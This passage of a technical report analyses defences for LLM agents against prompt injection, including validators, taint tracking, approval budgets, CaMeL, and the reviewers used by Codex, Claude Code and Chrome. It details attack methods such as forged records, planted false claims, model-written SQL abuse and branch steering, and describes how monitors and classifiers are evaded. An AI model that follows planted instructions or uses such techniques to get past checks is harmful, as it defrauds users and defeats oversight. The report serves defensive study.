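A compromised model can also send the reviewer one request after another. If a reviewer catches 90% of harmful requests and never tires, the chance of missing at least one is 10% after one request, 19% after two and 93% after 25. When Aljumaily and colleagues removed the validator and left only taint and human review, a compromised model carried out a severe action in every episode. Even with a reviewer whose attention never declined, it did so in 92.6% of episodes.

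An approval budget limits the number of requests in one episode. Once the agent has used it up, code refuses every further request without asking anyone. With no validator, a budget of two cut the share of episodes with severe actions from 100% to 37.4%, and a budget of one cut it to 17.3%. A budget of two had little effect on ordinary tasks, but a budget of one lowered their completion rate by about four percentage points.

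The budget is a deterministic limit on how often a person can make a mistake, but it can't ensure that any single decision is correct. For the accounts assistant, code could allow two requests per day for unusual payments and hold the rest until the manager starts a new session. The limit would also have to apply across sessions, or an attacker could wait for the next one.

### When one layer fails

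When one layer fails, layers that depend on it can fail too. In the simulations, if the program tracking taint missed every tainted session, human review no longer helped and harm returned to 0.69, the level with the strongest validator alone. Harm rose no further because the validator didn't depend on the taint label.

The same failure did more damage with a weaker validator, which saved work by asking for approval of most of the severe actions only if the session was tainted. When the taint tracking failed, nobody reviewed those actions, and a compromised model carried out a severe one in 7.7% of episodes, compared with 1.7% when a person still reviewed all severe actions. A company that removes one check because another makes it look unnecessary should consider what happens if the other check fails.

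Missing rules did more harm than missing taint labels. Aljumaily and colleagues removed rules at random from the strongest validator and measured the harm from a compromised model:

| Chance that each rule is present | Validator alone | Validator and taint-triggered review |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.69 | 0.27 |
| 80% | 1.62 | 0.80 |
| 60% | 3.21 | 2.17 |
| 0% | 10.00 | 10.00 |

Human review reduced the harm at every level except the last, but it never fully made up for the missing rules. With a fifth of the rules missing on average, the system with human review was slightly worse than a complete validator with no reviewer.

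### A proof about actions and a measurement of text

Shkolnikov (2026), in *Composable Trust for Language Models*, built a system that separates the guaranteed layer from the learned ones. It gives each input a trust level based on how it arrived. The operator's instruction ranks highest, followed by the user's request, then retrieved documents, then text from the web or tools. Nothing in the text can raise its level, and when the system combines several inputs, the result takes the lowest level among them.

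Ordinary code takes the task from the most trusted instruction and permits an outside action only if the inputs that control it are trusted enough. Because there are only a few trust levels, Shkolnikov could use a program to check all 8,729 combinations of inputs up to a certain size. Untrusted input could not change the task or authorise an action in any of them. A short mathematical argument extends the result to larger combinations.

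The proof doesn't depend on how the model behaves, but it assumes that the operator labels each source correctly and that nobody has tampered with the code. Untrusted content can supply data for an action that a trusted source has authorised. If the manager authorised a payment and the amount came from an email, `pay_invoice` would need a check on the amount.

The proof doesn't cover the wording of an answer, so Shkolnikov measured that separately with Gemma 4 26B, an open-weights model. Before the model answers, it rewrites the less trusted inputs to remove any commands while keeping the facts, and a program puts each result in a labelled block. These steps raised the share of injections that failed from 27% to 94%. The quality score on ordinary tasks fell from 77% to 73%.

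In a test with adaptive attacks, a different model wrote the injections and had up to ten attempts in each of 30 scenarios. The defence held in 87% of the scenarios, though with so few the true rate could be anywhere from 70% to 95%. No attack in these tests led to an unauthorised action. The successful ones changed the form or subject of the answer, for example by getting the model to write a haiku instead of summarising the relationship between two characters.

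The system did less well against planted falsehoods, which are closer to attack B. It kept them out of the answer 82% of the time, compared with 67% for the undefended model, but the sample was too small to show that the difference was real. The rewriting step removes commands but keeps factual claims, so false ones can get through.

### Sandboxes and network limits

A sandbox matters most when the agent can run programs, because a validator that permits a program can't check everything the program will do. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* describes how the company's own security testers attacked several agents over six months. The agents they exploited usually had the same weaknesses, including tools that could run any code, unrestricted network access, and passwords or access keys that the agent could read.

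Where a company had blocked most outgoing connections, the testers could not connect directly to the machine running the agent, so they had to work through the agent, which was slower and less reliable. They still obtained some access keys, because the agent could read the keys and gradually revealed them in the chat. NVIDIA therefore recommends both restricting the network and keeping such secrets where the agent can't reach them.

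The accounts assistant could run in a sandbox that connects only to the payment service and the company's mail server. An attacker then couldn't make it upload the order records to another website. The sandbox would not stop a fraudulent payment, because it allows connections to the payment service.

### What shipped agents use

#### Codex

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has an enforced boundary around a learned reviewer. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the operating system limits which files Codex can touch, usually to the current project, and network access is off by default. To go beyond these limits, Codex has to ask for approval.

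*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) introduced an option that sends these requests to a second agent instead of the user. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, this changes only who reviews a request. The second agent can approve a particular action, but turning on the option doesn't open the network or make more folders writable. The sandbox still limits everything Codex does without approval, but for approved actions, protection depends on the reviewing model's judgement.

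ChatGPT has an optional Lockdown Mode that limits outgoing network requests, so that an injection can't easily send private data to an attacker. Simon Willison welcomed it because the limits are deterministic. According to OpenAI's help page, quoted in Willison's *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”*, an injection in a web page or file could still affect the accuracy of an answer. Lockdown Mode would therefore do little against attack B.

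#### Claude Code

Claude Code relies more heavily on learned layers. Since August 2026, new sessions on most individual and team plans start in auto mode, where a classifier reviews tool calls that the user would otherwise have to approve. Fixed permission rules run before the classifier, and auto mode suspends any rule broad enough to let arbitrary code bypass it. A separate detector checks tool outputs for injections and adds a warning to the model's context when it flags one. If the classifier blocks three calls in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

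Auto mode also has "hard denies", which are actions the classifier is meant never to approve, such as sending secrets to an outside server. But the classifier still has to recognise that a command belongs to this category, so unless separate code enforces it, a hard deny is a learned defence with a strict instruction.

In the experiment with paid testers, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, far more than the testers did. Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three recent Claude models in auto mode. But even without auto mode, attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so the models' own resistance explains most of that result. The effect of a reviewer is clearer with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, where Auto-review cut the success rate from 19.03%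 to 5.83%. OpenAI has since updated Auto-review.

The attacks in that evaluation had been optimised against an older Claude model. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, later reported an attack on auto mode that he said worked 80% of the time. It got Claude Code to download an archive and run code that loaded a malicious file from the archive. In a few runs Claude noticed the malicious program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the attempt. The attack didn't rely on the model obeying a planted instruction, as Willison later acknowledged, so it may not count as prompt injection. Rehberger and Willison recommend running such agents in a sandbox with restricted network access.

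Anthropic says that auto mode doesn't eliminate risk because it relies on classification, and advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves.

#### Chrome and the influence of CaMeL

Google's browser agent combines the most layers. Nathan Parker of the Chrome security team described them in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (2025), when Google was preparing to release the agent. Google trains Gemini on known attacks, uses spotlighting, and runs a detector on every page the agent sees. A second model, the User Alignment Critic, reviews each proposed action and rejects any that don't serve the user's goal.

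Several checks in Chrome use fixed rules. One stops the agent from opening web addresses that the model has made up, since such an address could carry private data to an attacker. Another requires the user to confirm before the agent visits a site on a list of sensitive ones, such as banks. Google also designed a limit on which websites the agent may read from and which it may act on. The browser enforces this limit, but the limit depends partly on a model's judgement of which sites are relevant to the task. The first version that Google released tracked only the sites that the agent may both read and act on.

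No mainstream browser or coding agent appears to have adopted CaMeL's full design. Chrome comes closest. Parker says CaMeL and the Dual LLM pattern partly inspired its critic, and *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, August 2026) still described the critic as partly inspired by CaMeL.

Chrome's design resembles CaMeL's only to a limited extent. CaMeL's planner finishes before any untrusted text arrives, while Chrome's planner reads web pages and then decides what to do next. Chrome's critic receives only a description of the proposed action, so instructions on a page can't reach it directly, but the planner produces that action after reading the page. The critic is also a language model, so its approval is a learned judgement, whereas CaMeL uses a policy check.

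A browser agent often has to read the current page before it can choose its next step, so CaMeL's design would rule out much of the agent's work. A CaMeL-style design would be much easier to build for a narrower product such as the accounts assistant, whose payments follow from order records.

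## When does a deterministic check let a harmful action through?

A deterministic check returns the same result every time it receives the same call and the same records. An attacker who finds one harmful call that the check allows can therefore repeat it until someone changes the rule or the records.

### Deterministic and sound

Let $A$ be the set of calls that a validator accepts, and $S$ the set that the company would accept if it knew all the facts. The validator is sound if:

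$$A \subseteq S$$

Determinism means only that the same inputs always produce the same decision. A validator that accepts every payment is deterministic but not sound. One that rejects every payment is both deterministic and sound, but it is useless, so the company also wants $A$ to include most of $S$. Aljumaily and colleagues tested only deterministic validators, and even the strictest let through one of the 33 disguised attacks.

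Whether a call belongs in $S$ often depends on facts that the validator can't observe. A payment of £4,200 to S-104 is right if the parts arrived and wrong if the company cancelled the order. The validator has to rely on a record or signal of what happened, which an attacker may be able to change.

### Signs that an attacker can forge

Suppose the company's validator releases a payment only if the supplier's tracking page contains the word "delivered". The validator is ordinary code, but the supplier writes the page, so a dishonest supplier can satisfy the rule by adding one word.

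In *Forgeable Confirmation in Automated Computer Security Testing*, Fujiyama and Shamim (2026) studied this weakness in software that attacks a system with permission and then decides whether each attack worked. The software reports a finding as fact if a fixed rule confirms it, but as an opinion if a language model judges it. Someone who can forge the confirmation can push a false alarm to the top of a security team's queue.

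In a small test with ten cases, researchers added misleading text to the server's responses. A rule that searches for database error messages wrongly confirmed all ten. Of five language models acting as judges, three were never fooled, and the worst was fooled in 20% of cases. This comparison is weaker than it seems because the rule is meant to detect SQL injection, while the evidence concerned access permissions. The rule had also never confirmed a real finding in that data.

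The researchers then attacked a rule that did confirm real findings. It looked for signs that a server had given sensitive data to someone who hadn't logged in. They used 147 cases in which neither the rule nor any of eight judges had raised an alarm. The rule failed once the attacker controlled 2% of the response, or about six characters. The judges that failed typically did so at about 50%, and three of the eight hardly failed at all. All eight judges were fairly small open-weights models.

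Rewriting the rule didn't solve the problem. Of six versions, the simplest two raised a false alarm in 88% of cases when a harmless sentence mentioned a password. The two that resisted such sentences also raised alarms on 66% and 79% of unaltered responses.

The software had 15 deterministic rules in all, and the researchers forged nine. The six that held relied on evidence that the attacker couldn't write or predict:

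- Two looked for a value that the tester had planted or generated for that test.
- Two read the server's stored data back separately, to see whether a change had taken effect.
- Two waited for the tested system to contact a machine that the tester controlled.

Whether a check let a harmful action through depended on where its deciding evidence came from. Fujiyama and Shamim read the source code of 16 other rules and, before trying to forge any, predicted which ones they could. Under their original assumptions, 13 of the 16 predictions were right, and all 16 were right once they allowed for a slightly more capable attacker.

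Even the six rules that held are sound only against an outsider who can alter a response. The tested server receives the secret value and the contact address during the test, so a hostile server can use both. The accounts assistant has a similar limit, because a delivery record from the company's own warehouse protects against a dishonest supplier but not against a dishonest warehouse employee.

Requiring stronger evidence can also leave real findings unconfirmed. The researchers tested a policy that required either evidence from outside the attacker's reach or agreement between two weaker rules. Forged confirmations fell from 97% to 0%, but the policy confirmed only 18% of the findings that the original rules had confirmed. The 18% is a rough figure because those rules also supplied the labels for real findings. When the remaining findings were referred to a person, none were missed, but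 97% of the attacked cases were referred too. An attacker could therefore swamp the reviewer without a limit on the number of requests.

When either the rule or the judges could confirm a finding, attackers forged 99% of confirmations, compared with 97% for the rule alone and 6% for the judges alone. A second check adds protection only if both checks must approve an action.

### Well-formed calls based on forged data

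A model can also propose a harmful call because it attributes data to the wrong source. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happens. The result of a tool call usually mixes data that a service sets, such as an email's sender, with data that an outsider writes, such as its body. A conventional program separates the two by following the record's exact format. The model reads everything as text, so an attacker can write a body that imitates a second record with a false sender. The imitation often works even when its format is slightly wrong.

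Planted text can cause a harmful action even while the model is following the user's task. Suppose the manager asks the assistant to pay whatever the head of purchasing approved this week. An attacker's email contains what looks like a separate message from the head of purchasing, approving £9,000 for S-207. The model proposes the payment, and the argument checks accept it because the supplier is valid and the amount is under the £10,000 limit. A capability based on the order record would still block the payment, even if the model misidentifies the sender.

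Choi and colleagues demonstrated such attacks on two kinds of agent:

- **Browser agents.** Planted text on a page led Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and the open-source agent Nanobrowser to click a button that the attacker had chosen, such as one that makes a purchase.
- **Coding agents.** Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI ran a stranger's command as if a project's maintainer had recommended it. They also accepted a code change after reviewing a harmless forgery in place of the real code.

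Human approval did little to help. Claude in Chrome asked before clicking but didn't say which element it would click, and the coding agents justified their requests for approval with the same mistaken reading. The attack failed against ChatGPT Atlas, which gives page elements random identifiers that an attacker can't easily predict. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic acknowledged the reports.

The researchers also added 108 data attacks to AgentDojo and ran them against GPT-5.2. With no added defence, the data attacks succeeded 49.1% of the time, while the benchmark's 935 attacks with planted instructions succeeded 0.2% of the time. Some successes may have been wrong answers rather than harmful actions, since the scoring counted both as successes. But the difference suggests that training a model to ignore instructions in data does little to teach it which data to believe.

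| Defence | Data attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 49.1% | 86.5% |
| Random labels on field names | 28.7% | 83.3% |
| Progent | 22.2% | 81.4% |
| CaMeL, strict tracking | 0% | 36.5% |

A detector trained on planted instructions missed all 108 attacks. Progent blocked an attack only when its policy restricted the argument the attacker had corrupted. CaMeL without a policy still let 25.0% of attacks through because its quarantined model misread the forged records and returned false values.

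Choi and colleagues propose separating trusted from untrusted data within each tool result. CaMeL's strict version does this by labelling every field and setting a rule for each argument, but it has a low task completion rate. In an alternative that reduces task completion less, a program adds a fresh random code to each field name, and the model is instructed to accept only fields with that code. Most attacks that got past this defence added a false entry to a list that the agent processed as a whole, for example when totalling a set of transactions.

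In another test, removing punctuation that could imitate a record's format stopped nearly all the attacks on one common format. It also damaged web addresses and file paths, which lowered accuracy on ordinary questions from 81–85% to 68–72%.

### Permitted actions that are enough for harm

A deterministic check can let a harmful action through when the attacker needs only what the rules already allow. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Fogel warned that allow-lists made some attacks easier because the commands the attacker needed were already approved.

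#### Queries written by a model

Parameterised queries don't help if the model writes the database command itself. *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks* (Pedro, Carreira and colleagues, 2023) tested a mock job site whose chatbot turned questions into SQL. Its database connection could run any statement on any table. Attacks on the chatbot, which used GPT-3.5, deleted a table, changed another user's details and revealed the whole user table. Each attack succeeded in all 30 attempts. The database accepted the queries because they were valid and the connection had permission to run them.

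Those results are old, and Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026) could not reproduce similar attacks on newer models in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, though they didn't try to improve the attacks. They still recommend limits outside the model, such as a read-only database account, a list of permitted tables, and code that analyses each query and rejects destructive ones.

A read-only query can do harm too. If the accounts assistant may read the supplier table, an injected query could retrieve every supplier's bank details. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe a publicly documented case in which a shop's chatbot looked up any order number it received. The numbers were valid, but the code didn't check that the order belonged to the person asking, so the chatbot disclosed other customers' addresses. The code should have searched only that person's orders.

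#### A list in the wrong place

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian tested a concert site's assistant with a tool that could fetch any web address, including internal administrative pages. With no restrictions, Llama 3.3 70B complied with all 40 direct attacks, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 complied with none.

The researchers then wrote a list of permitted addresses into the model's instructions. This stopped the direct attacks on all seven models tested. But when a planted concert review claimed that the list had changed, Llama fetched a forbidden page in all ten trials, compared with six without the list. The trials were all in one conversation, so the increase is only weak evidence that the list made Llama more vulnerable. But the list clearly failed to protect Llama, because an allow-list in a prompt is not a deterministic check. The researchers recommend that the model supply only an event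 identifier and that code build the address from it.

#### Harm from a combination of permissions

An action can also be harmless when it is allowed but cause damage later. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* that an assistant blocked from the command line can still cause harm by editing source code, because a developer may later run what it wrote. In one version of GitHub Copilot, an injection could make the assistant edit the settings file that determined which commands needed approval.

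Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally, which lets an injection steal data. Under Meta's "rule of two", an agent should have at most two of these without human approval. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Fogel considers both ideas helpful but points out that some attacks have worked with only two. An accounts assistant could lose money even if it had no access to private data.

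### Can developers fix these faults like other bugs?

Willison (2025) argues that mistakes in a deterministic defence, unlike a model's failures, can be fixed. If someone reports that he has applied parameterised queries wrongly, he can correct the mistake and be fully protected against SQL injection again, which he could not do with a defence that worked only 99% of the time.

Two reported bugs give some support to this argument. Liu and colleagues report that in versions of the coding assistant Cursor before 2.3, some commands built into the command line bypassed the allow-list even when it was empty. A developer who closes such a gap can add those commands to the tests that run before each release. Choi and colleagues likewise found that CaMeL's normal version lost taint labels when its quarantined model extracted values, and they reported the bug to its developers. Retraining a model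 after it fails can make similar failures less likely, but nobody can list the inputs that would still make it fail.

The argument for a deterministic check is strongest when the right decision depends only on the call and on records that the company controls. An engineer can test `pay_invoice` with wrong suppliers, excessive amounts and unusual number formats, and a reviewer can trace where each value in the rule comes from. The argument is weaker for a tool that accepts any database query or command, because there are too many harmful uses to list. *APEX* (2026), a paper on another defence for agents, adds that tightening the rules for open-ended tasks blocks work the user wanted. A company can often avoid this by replacing the general tool with several narrow ones.

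Forged data is harder to deal with because the code may have no bug. If an attacker has changed the record that a validator uses, the validator can compare every value correctly and still approve a fraudulent payment. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe a scenario in which a malicious web page makes a user's browser save a false payment address in an assistant's long-term memory. In a later session, the assistant retrieves the address as established fact. Labels showing where data came from would help only if they were accurate, and *APEX* warns that some defences have a model reconstruct the data's origin after it has read the injection.

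The fix in such cases is to get the deciding fact from a source the attacker can't alter. For example, before changing a supplier's bank details, a company could phone the supplier on a number it already had. If there is no independent source, correcting the code won't make the rule reliable, and the company has to refuse the action, ask someone to investigate or accept the risk.

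## Why do false statements in free prose get past validators?

A validator can check which tool sends a report, who receives it and what format it has. All of these can be correct even when a sentence in the report is false. One false sentence is enough for attack B, in which the attacker wants the accounts assistant to tell the manager that a supplier passed an audit that never took place.

Suppose the assistant sends its weekly report by calling `send_report(recipient, text)`. The attacker still controls the account of S-207, the former supplier, and wants the company to start buying from it again. An email from S-207 leads the model to add one sentence to an otherwise accurate report: "S-207 passed its annual audit in September." The call then goes through the same kinds of check that stopped the forged payment:

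- The list of allowed tools includes `send_report`, because the assistant can't do its job without it.
- The argument checks find the manager's address in `recipient` and a string of acceptable length in `text`.
- The manager asked for a weekly report, so trusted code issued a capability for one report to the manager, and the call matches it.
- The information-flow rule for messages requires a trusted recipient but accepts untrusted text.

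The program delivers the report, and every check has worked as intended. The company could also require the text to draw only on trusted sources, but the validator would then reject every report that uses a supplier's email, including the accurate ones.

### Wording doesn't show whether a claim is true

An engineer might add a rule that rejects any report containing the words "passed its annual audit". The model could instead write that the auditors found no problems at S-207, or that its certification is up to date. Either sentence would leave the manager with much the same belief, and nobody can list every sentence that would. The rule would also block useful sentences, such as a warning that S-207 claims it passed its annual audit but has sent no certificate.

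Better language processing wouldn't remove the difficulty. "S-207 has passed its latest audit" may be false this year and true next year, so a program that looks only at the text must either accept the false report or reject the true one, even if it recognises every paraphrase. An assistant that can't verify a claimed approval faces the same trade-off.

An experiment by Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian shows how little the wording of a message can reveal. They wrote 4,200 pairs of professional emails that differed in a single clause, which either claimed that the assistant already had authority to act or made a neutral request. Two of Meta's injection detectors, Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the two kinds apart, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Neither kind of email contained the usual vocabulary of an injection. The detectors didn't have to judge whether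 a claim of authority was true, which they couldn't have done from the email alone.

#### Facts the validator doesn't have

Code can check some claims in a report against the company's records. If the report says the company paid S-104 £4,200, code can look for that payment in the ledger. It could check the audit claim the same way if the company kept a register of audits. But another customer may have commissioned the audit, and then the company would have no record of it. A claim that S-207's new managers are well regarded would be harder still to check, because no single record could settle it.

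Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian point out that an attacker can keep inventing new contexts, while each verification method covers only some of them. A company that adds an audit register can check audit claims, but the attacker can switch to a claim about delivery times or insurance.

### Misleading reports without a false sentence

An attacker may be able to mislead readers just by having the model omit a fact. Suppose the warehouse emails to say that parts from S-207 failed inspection, and an injection gets the model to leave this out of the weekly report. Every remaining sentence is true, so even a perfect sentence-by-sentence fact-checker would find no error.

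Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, tested this kind of distortion in software that helps security teams read computer logs. Attackers write parts of those logs, because a server records the web addresses and usernames they try. The researchers planted text in logs of simulated attacks and asked GPT-4o-mini to label each log, summarise it or recommend a response. They counted a summary as distorted if it followed the planted instruction, omitted the attack or wrongly concluded that the activity was harmless.

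The most effective planted text imitated the end of the log followed by a finished analysis. With no defence, it distorted 96% of summaries. When the task was to choose a label instead, it led the model to label the attack as harmless only 17% of the time. The measured rate of explicit "benign" labels in the summaries was 0%, so a monitor that looked for that label would have missed essentially all the distorted summaries.

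Pandey and Bhujang reduced the problem by restricting the model's output to prepared templates, but 38% of summaries were still misleading because the model could choose a template that didn't fit the evidence. They tested one small, fairly old model on synthetic logs, with 120 simulated attacks per condition, so the percentages may not apply to current models.

Training a model to ignore injections can also make its reports less complete. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian asked two models to summarise about 4,300 emails in which people had hidden injections, and to flag suspicious content. Neither model sent an email in response to an injection. But the ordinary Llama model flagged 89.8% of the injections, while Meta SecAlign, the version trained to resist them, flagged only 54.6%.

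### What CaMeL guarantees about text

In CaMeL, a planner writes the whole program before any untrusted text arrives. This design gives some of the strongest guarantees about tool calls, but it doesn't guarantee that a report is true. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) explain why in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*. Their team includes two of CaMeL's designers, Ilia Shumailov and Florian Tramèr.

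Control-flow integrity means that the planner alone fixes which calls can run, in what order and under what conditions. Data-flow security means that untrusted data can't manipulate the arguments of those calls or the values that decide between branches. Separating the planner from untrusted text guarantees control-flow integrity but not data-flow security, because malicious content can still shape what the quarantined model returns.

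For the weekly report, the planner's program might fetch the emails, have the quarantined model summarise them and send the summary to the manager. S-207's email can't add a payment to that program or change the recipient, but it can make the quarantined model include the false audit sentence in the summary, which the program then sends as planned.

A false answer can also change which permitted action the program takes. Suppose the planner wrote a program that marks a supplier as "ready for renewal" if the emails show that it passed its audit, and "needs review" otherwise. An attacker who produces a false "yes" selects the first branch without adding anything to the program. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. They demonstrate it on agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. A fake cookie notice inside an advertisement can lead such an agent to an attacker's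 website.

CaMeL's policies on tool arguments can't check whether a report is true. Foerster and colleagues point out that such policies need tools whose arguments have a clear meaning, unlike the screen position of a click. Code can check a report's recipient because that argument has a clear meaning. The manager can understand the report's text, but the code handles it only as a string with a label showing where it came from.

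### The harm comes after the check

Attack B causes harm when the manager believes the audit sentence and signs a contract with S-207. The manager has the authority to sign, and may do so in a system that isn't connected to the assistant. A validator in that system would allow the signature, because the manager is authorised and the decision is permitted.

The reader could also be another language model. Companies increasingly divide work among several agents, with one agent passing tasks to the others in ordinary language. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that such a system isn't safe even if every agent in it uses CaMeL.

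In their demonstration, a user asked a coordinating agent to send a colleague a summary of job applicants over Slack. One agent fetched the records from a database where the researchers had planted an instruction to email the data to an outsider. That agent and the coordinator kept to their original programs, but the coordinator put the summary into its message to a third agent, which sends notifications. The third agent's planner treated the whole message as its user's request and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to the outsider.

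Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because the text loses its untrusted label when it passes from one agent to the next. They divided AgentDojo's tools among teams of agents and ran 949 attacks on each of five models. On average, 12.9% succeeded without CaMeL and 0.2% when each agent used CaMeL separately. Every attack that succeeded against CaMeL involved boundary laundering. No attacks succeeded when agents sent each other instructions and untrusted data through separate channels and kept the labels intact. However, the attacks came from a fixed benchmark, and GPT-5.5 resisted all of them even without CaMeL, so this result doesn't show whether the method would stop stronger attacks.

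Separate channels stop text from becoming a command, but they don't ensure that the text is true. If the company added a purchasing agent that read the weekly report, separate channels could prevent S-207's email from adding steps to that agent's program. The agent could still receive the false audit claim as data and pass it on, or use it to choose between steps its planner had already written.

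### The falsified status report

When Aljumaily and colleagues tested real models, the only task their strongest validator left open to attack was a status report about pressure in industrial equipment. The validator could confirm that the agent was allowed to write the file, but it had no rule for checking whether the pressure was really normal.

Before running their first simulations, Aljumaily and colleagues predicted that most attacks that got past a sound monitor would be false or misleading content inside permitted actions. They conclude that adding more argument checks can't reduce the number of these attacks.

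The larger model's 7.7% success rate comes from one task in 13, so it depends heavily on the choice of tasks. If half the tasks had involved writing reports, and the model had been as easy to mislead in each, the rate would have been about 50%. Aljumaily and colleagues wrote the tasks themselves and didn't weight them by how common they are in real work. The 7.7% figure is therefore not a good estimate of risk for a company whose assistant mostly writes summaries.

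#### Why the count is probably too low

The program that scored these reports looked for the attacker's exact phrase, so it missed paraphrases, just as a rule that blocks a phrase would. If the model reports in its own words that the pressure is fine, the program doesn't count the attack as successful, even though an operator may be just as badly misled.

Hand-checking found an example of this. One report called the pressure nominal without using the exact phrase, and one of the two human raters counted it as an attempt at the attacker's goal although the program had not. Hand-checking also found a possible error in the other direction, in a report that contained the exact phrase alongside figures that contradicted it. The program counted that report but the same rater did not, perhaps because a careful reader would have noticed the contradiction.

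Such cases were rare in the samples, but the samples covered all kinds of attack, and most attacks other than false prose involve an action that a program can identify precisely. For example, a program can check whether a file was deleted, regardless of what the model wrote about it. The effect of false prose depends on what it leads the reader to believe, which phrase matching can measure only roughly.

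#### Why the harm score may be too low

In the simulations, a compromised model behind the strongest validator causes an average harm of 0.69, but this figure depends heavily on the score of 3 given to every written file. If a report wrongly describes the pressure as normal and an operator leaves dangerous equipment running, the result could be as bad as an unauthorised change to the equipment, which scores 9. If every successful attack scored 9, the average harm would be 2.08, and the share of episodes with a severe action, defined as 8 or above, would rise from zero to 23.1%. Scoring every false report at 9 would be too harsh, since many do little damage.

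### When a model explains a certified result

False prose can reach the user even when a program has already established the right answer. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops*, studied systems that answer questions with a logic solver. A language model translates the user's question into a formula, the solver decides whether the formula can be true, and the model explains the result to the user. Earlier research had concentrated on the first two steps. Huang and Deng assumed those were correct and examined the third, which they call narration.

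Suppose a company wants to know whether its payment rules prevent anyone from paying the same invoice twice. An engineer writes a formula that can be true exactly when the rules allow a double payment, then runs a solver on it. The solver returns "satisfiable" if it finds a way to pay twice and "unsatisfiable" if there is none. Another program can check the solver's work, for example by trying every combination of values when the formula is small.

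Four things need separate names:

- The **verdict**, $v$, is the solver's certified result, either satisfiable or unsatisfiable.
- The **restated verdict**, $\hat{v}(a)$, is the result that the model's answer $a$ attributes to the solver.
- The **conclusion**, $\hat{e}(a)$, is what the answer tells the user, namely that the rules hold or that they fail.
- The **right conclusion**, $\rho(v)$, follows from the verdict by a fixed translation. Here, unsatisfiable becomes "hold" and satisfiable becomes "fail".

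The attacker can't alter the solver or its verdict but can place text in the formula or in a note beside the result. The model reads both before it answers. The attack succeeds if the model gives the opposite of the right conclusion. In a compliant flip, the model also misreports the verdict. In a stealthy flip, it reports the verdict correctly but still draws the wrong conclusion, for example by writing that the solver found the formula unsatisfiable but double payments are possible.

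#### What a monitor has to compare

Huang and Deng consider three monitors. The verdict monitor checks whether the model restated the verdict correctly, $\hat{v}(a)=v$. The consistency monitor checks whether the conclusion follows from the restated verdict, $\hat{e}(a)=\rho(\hat{v}(a))$. The conclusion monitor checks whether the conclusion follows from the true verdict, $\hat{e}(a)=\rho(v)$. The table shows what each monitor does when the solver's verdict is "unsatisfiable", which means the rules hold.

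| Answer | Restated verdict | Conclusion | Verdict monitor | Consistency monitor | Conclusion monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | Unsatisfiable | Hold | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| Stealthy flip | Unsatisfiable | Fail | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| Compliant flip | Satisfiable | Fail | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects |

Their first theorem is that the conclusion monitor catches every flip and raises no false alarms, while the verdict monitor misses every stealthy flip and the consistency monitor misses every compliant one. The verdict monitor can't reject a stealthy flip without also rejecting a faithful answer, because both give it the same two inputs, the true verdict and a correct restatement. Running the verdict and consistency monitors together would catch both kinds of flip, but only because the pair reads both the true verdict and the conclusion.

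The same mistake is easy to make with the accounts assistant. Suppose the company keeps an audit register, and the report reads: "The register shows no audit for S-207, but the supplier has since passed, so we can renew the contract." A validator that compares the quoted entry with the register finds a match, but it doesn't check the claim that the supplier has since passed. The manager then acts on that claim.

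#### When complete detection is possible

The second theorem shows that a monitor can catch every flip without false alarms exactly when the right conclusion, $\rho(v)$, can be computed from the verdict $v$. Such a monitor has to compute $\rho(v)$ to compare it with what the model wrote, so it could also give $\rho(v)$ to the user. It would then be an enforcer, a program that replaces the model's conclusion with the right one. Conversely, a monitor can detect every flip by comparing an enforcer's output with the model's conclusion.

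If code can compute the conclusion, the enforcer reduces the rate of flipped conclusions to zero, provided that the formula correctly represents the user's question. If it can't, neither program can exist. For example, a register with a yes or no for every supplier would let code answer "did S-207 pass?" But the register wouldn't determine whether S-207 is a good company to buy from, so no enforcer could use it to check that conclusion.

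Huang and Deng overstate the second case when they write that no defence on the output could then keep the flip rate below one. The theorem rules out a guarantee based on the verdict, but its proof assumes the attacker can choose the conclusion freely, and real attackers have less control. In Huang and Deng's own tests, models often resisted even when nothing enforced the right answer.

#### Results for five models

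Huang and Deng tested five open-weights models with 8 to 20 billion parameters. Each model received a formula and its certified verdict, wrote an explanation, and ended with the verdict and the conclusion on separate lines. The task was not too difficult for the models, since without an attack four of them always gave the right conclusion and Llama flipped it in only 4 of 240 cases.

The researchers tested four kinds of injection, with 24 attempts per kind on each model, or 480 in total. The models gave the wrong conclusion in 295 attempts (61%). The next table compares the four kinds and shows the results with a hardened prompt, which told the model that the formula and notes were untrusted, that it should ignore any instructions in them, and that nothing could override the verdict.

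| Injected text | Flipped, ordinary prompt | Of all attempts, stealthy flips | Flipped, hardened prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command in the formula | 70% | 57% | 7% |
| False correction in the formula | 47% | 18% | 14% |
| Command in a note | 57% | 27% | 17% |
| False confirmation in a note | 71% | 39% | 18% |
| All four | 61% | 35% | 14% |

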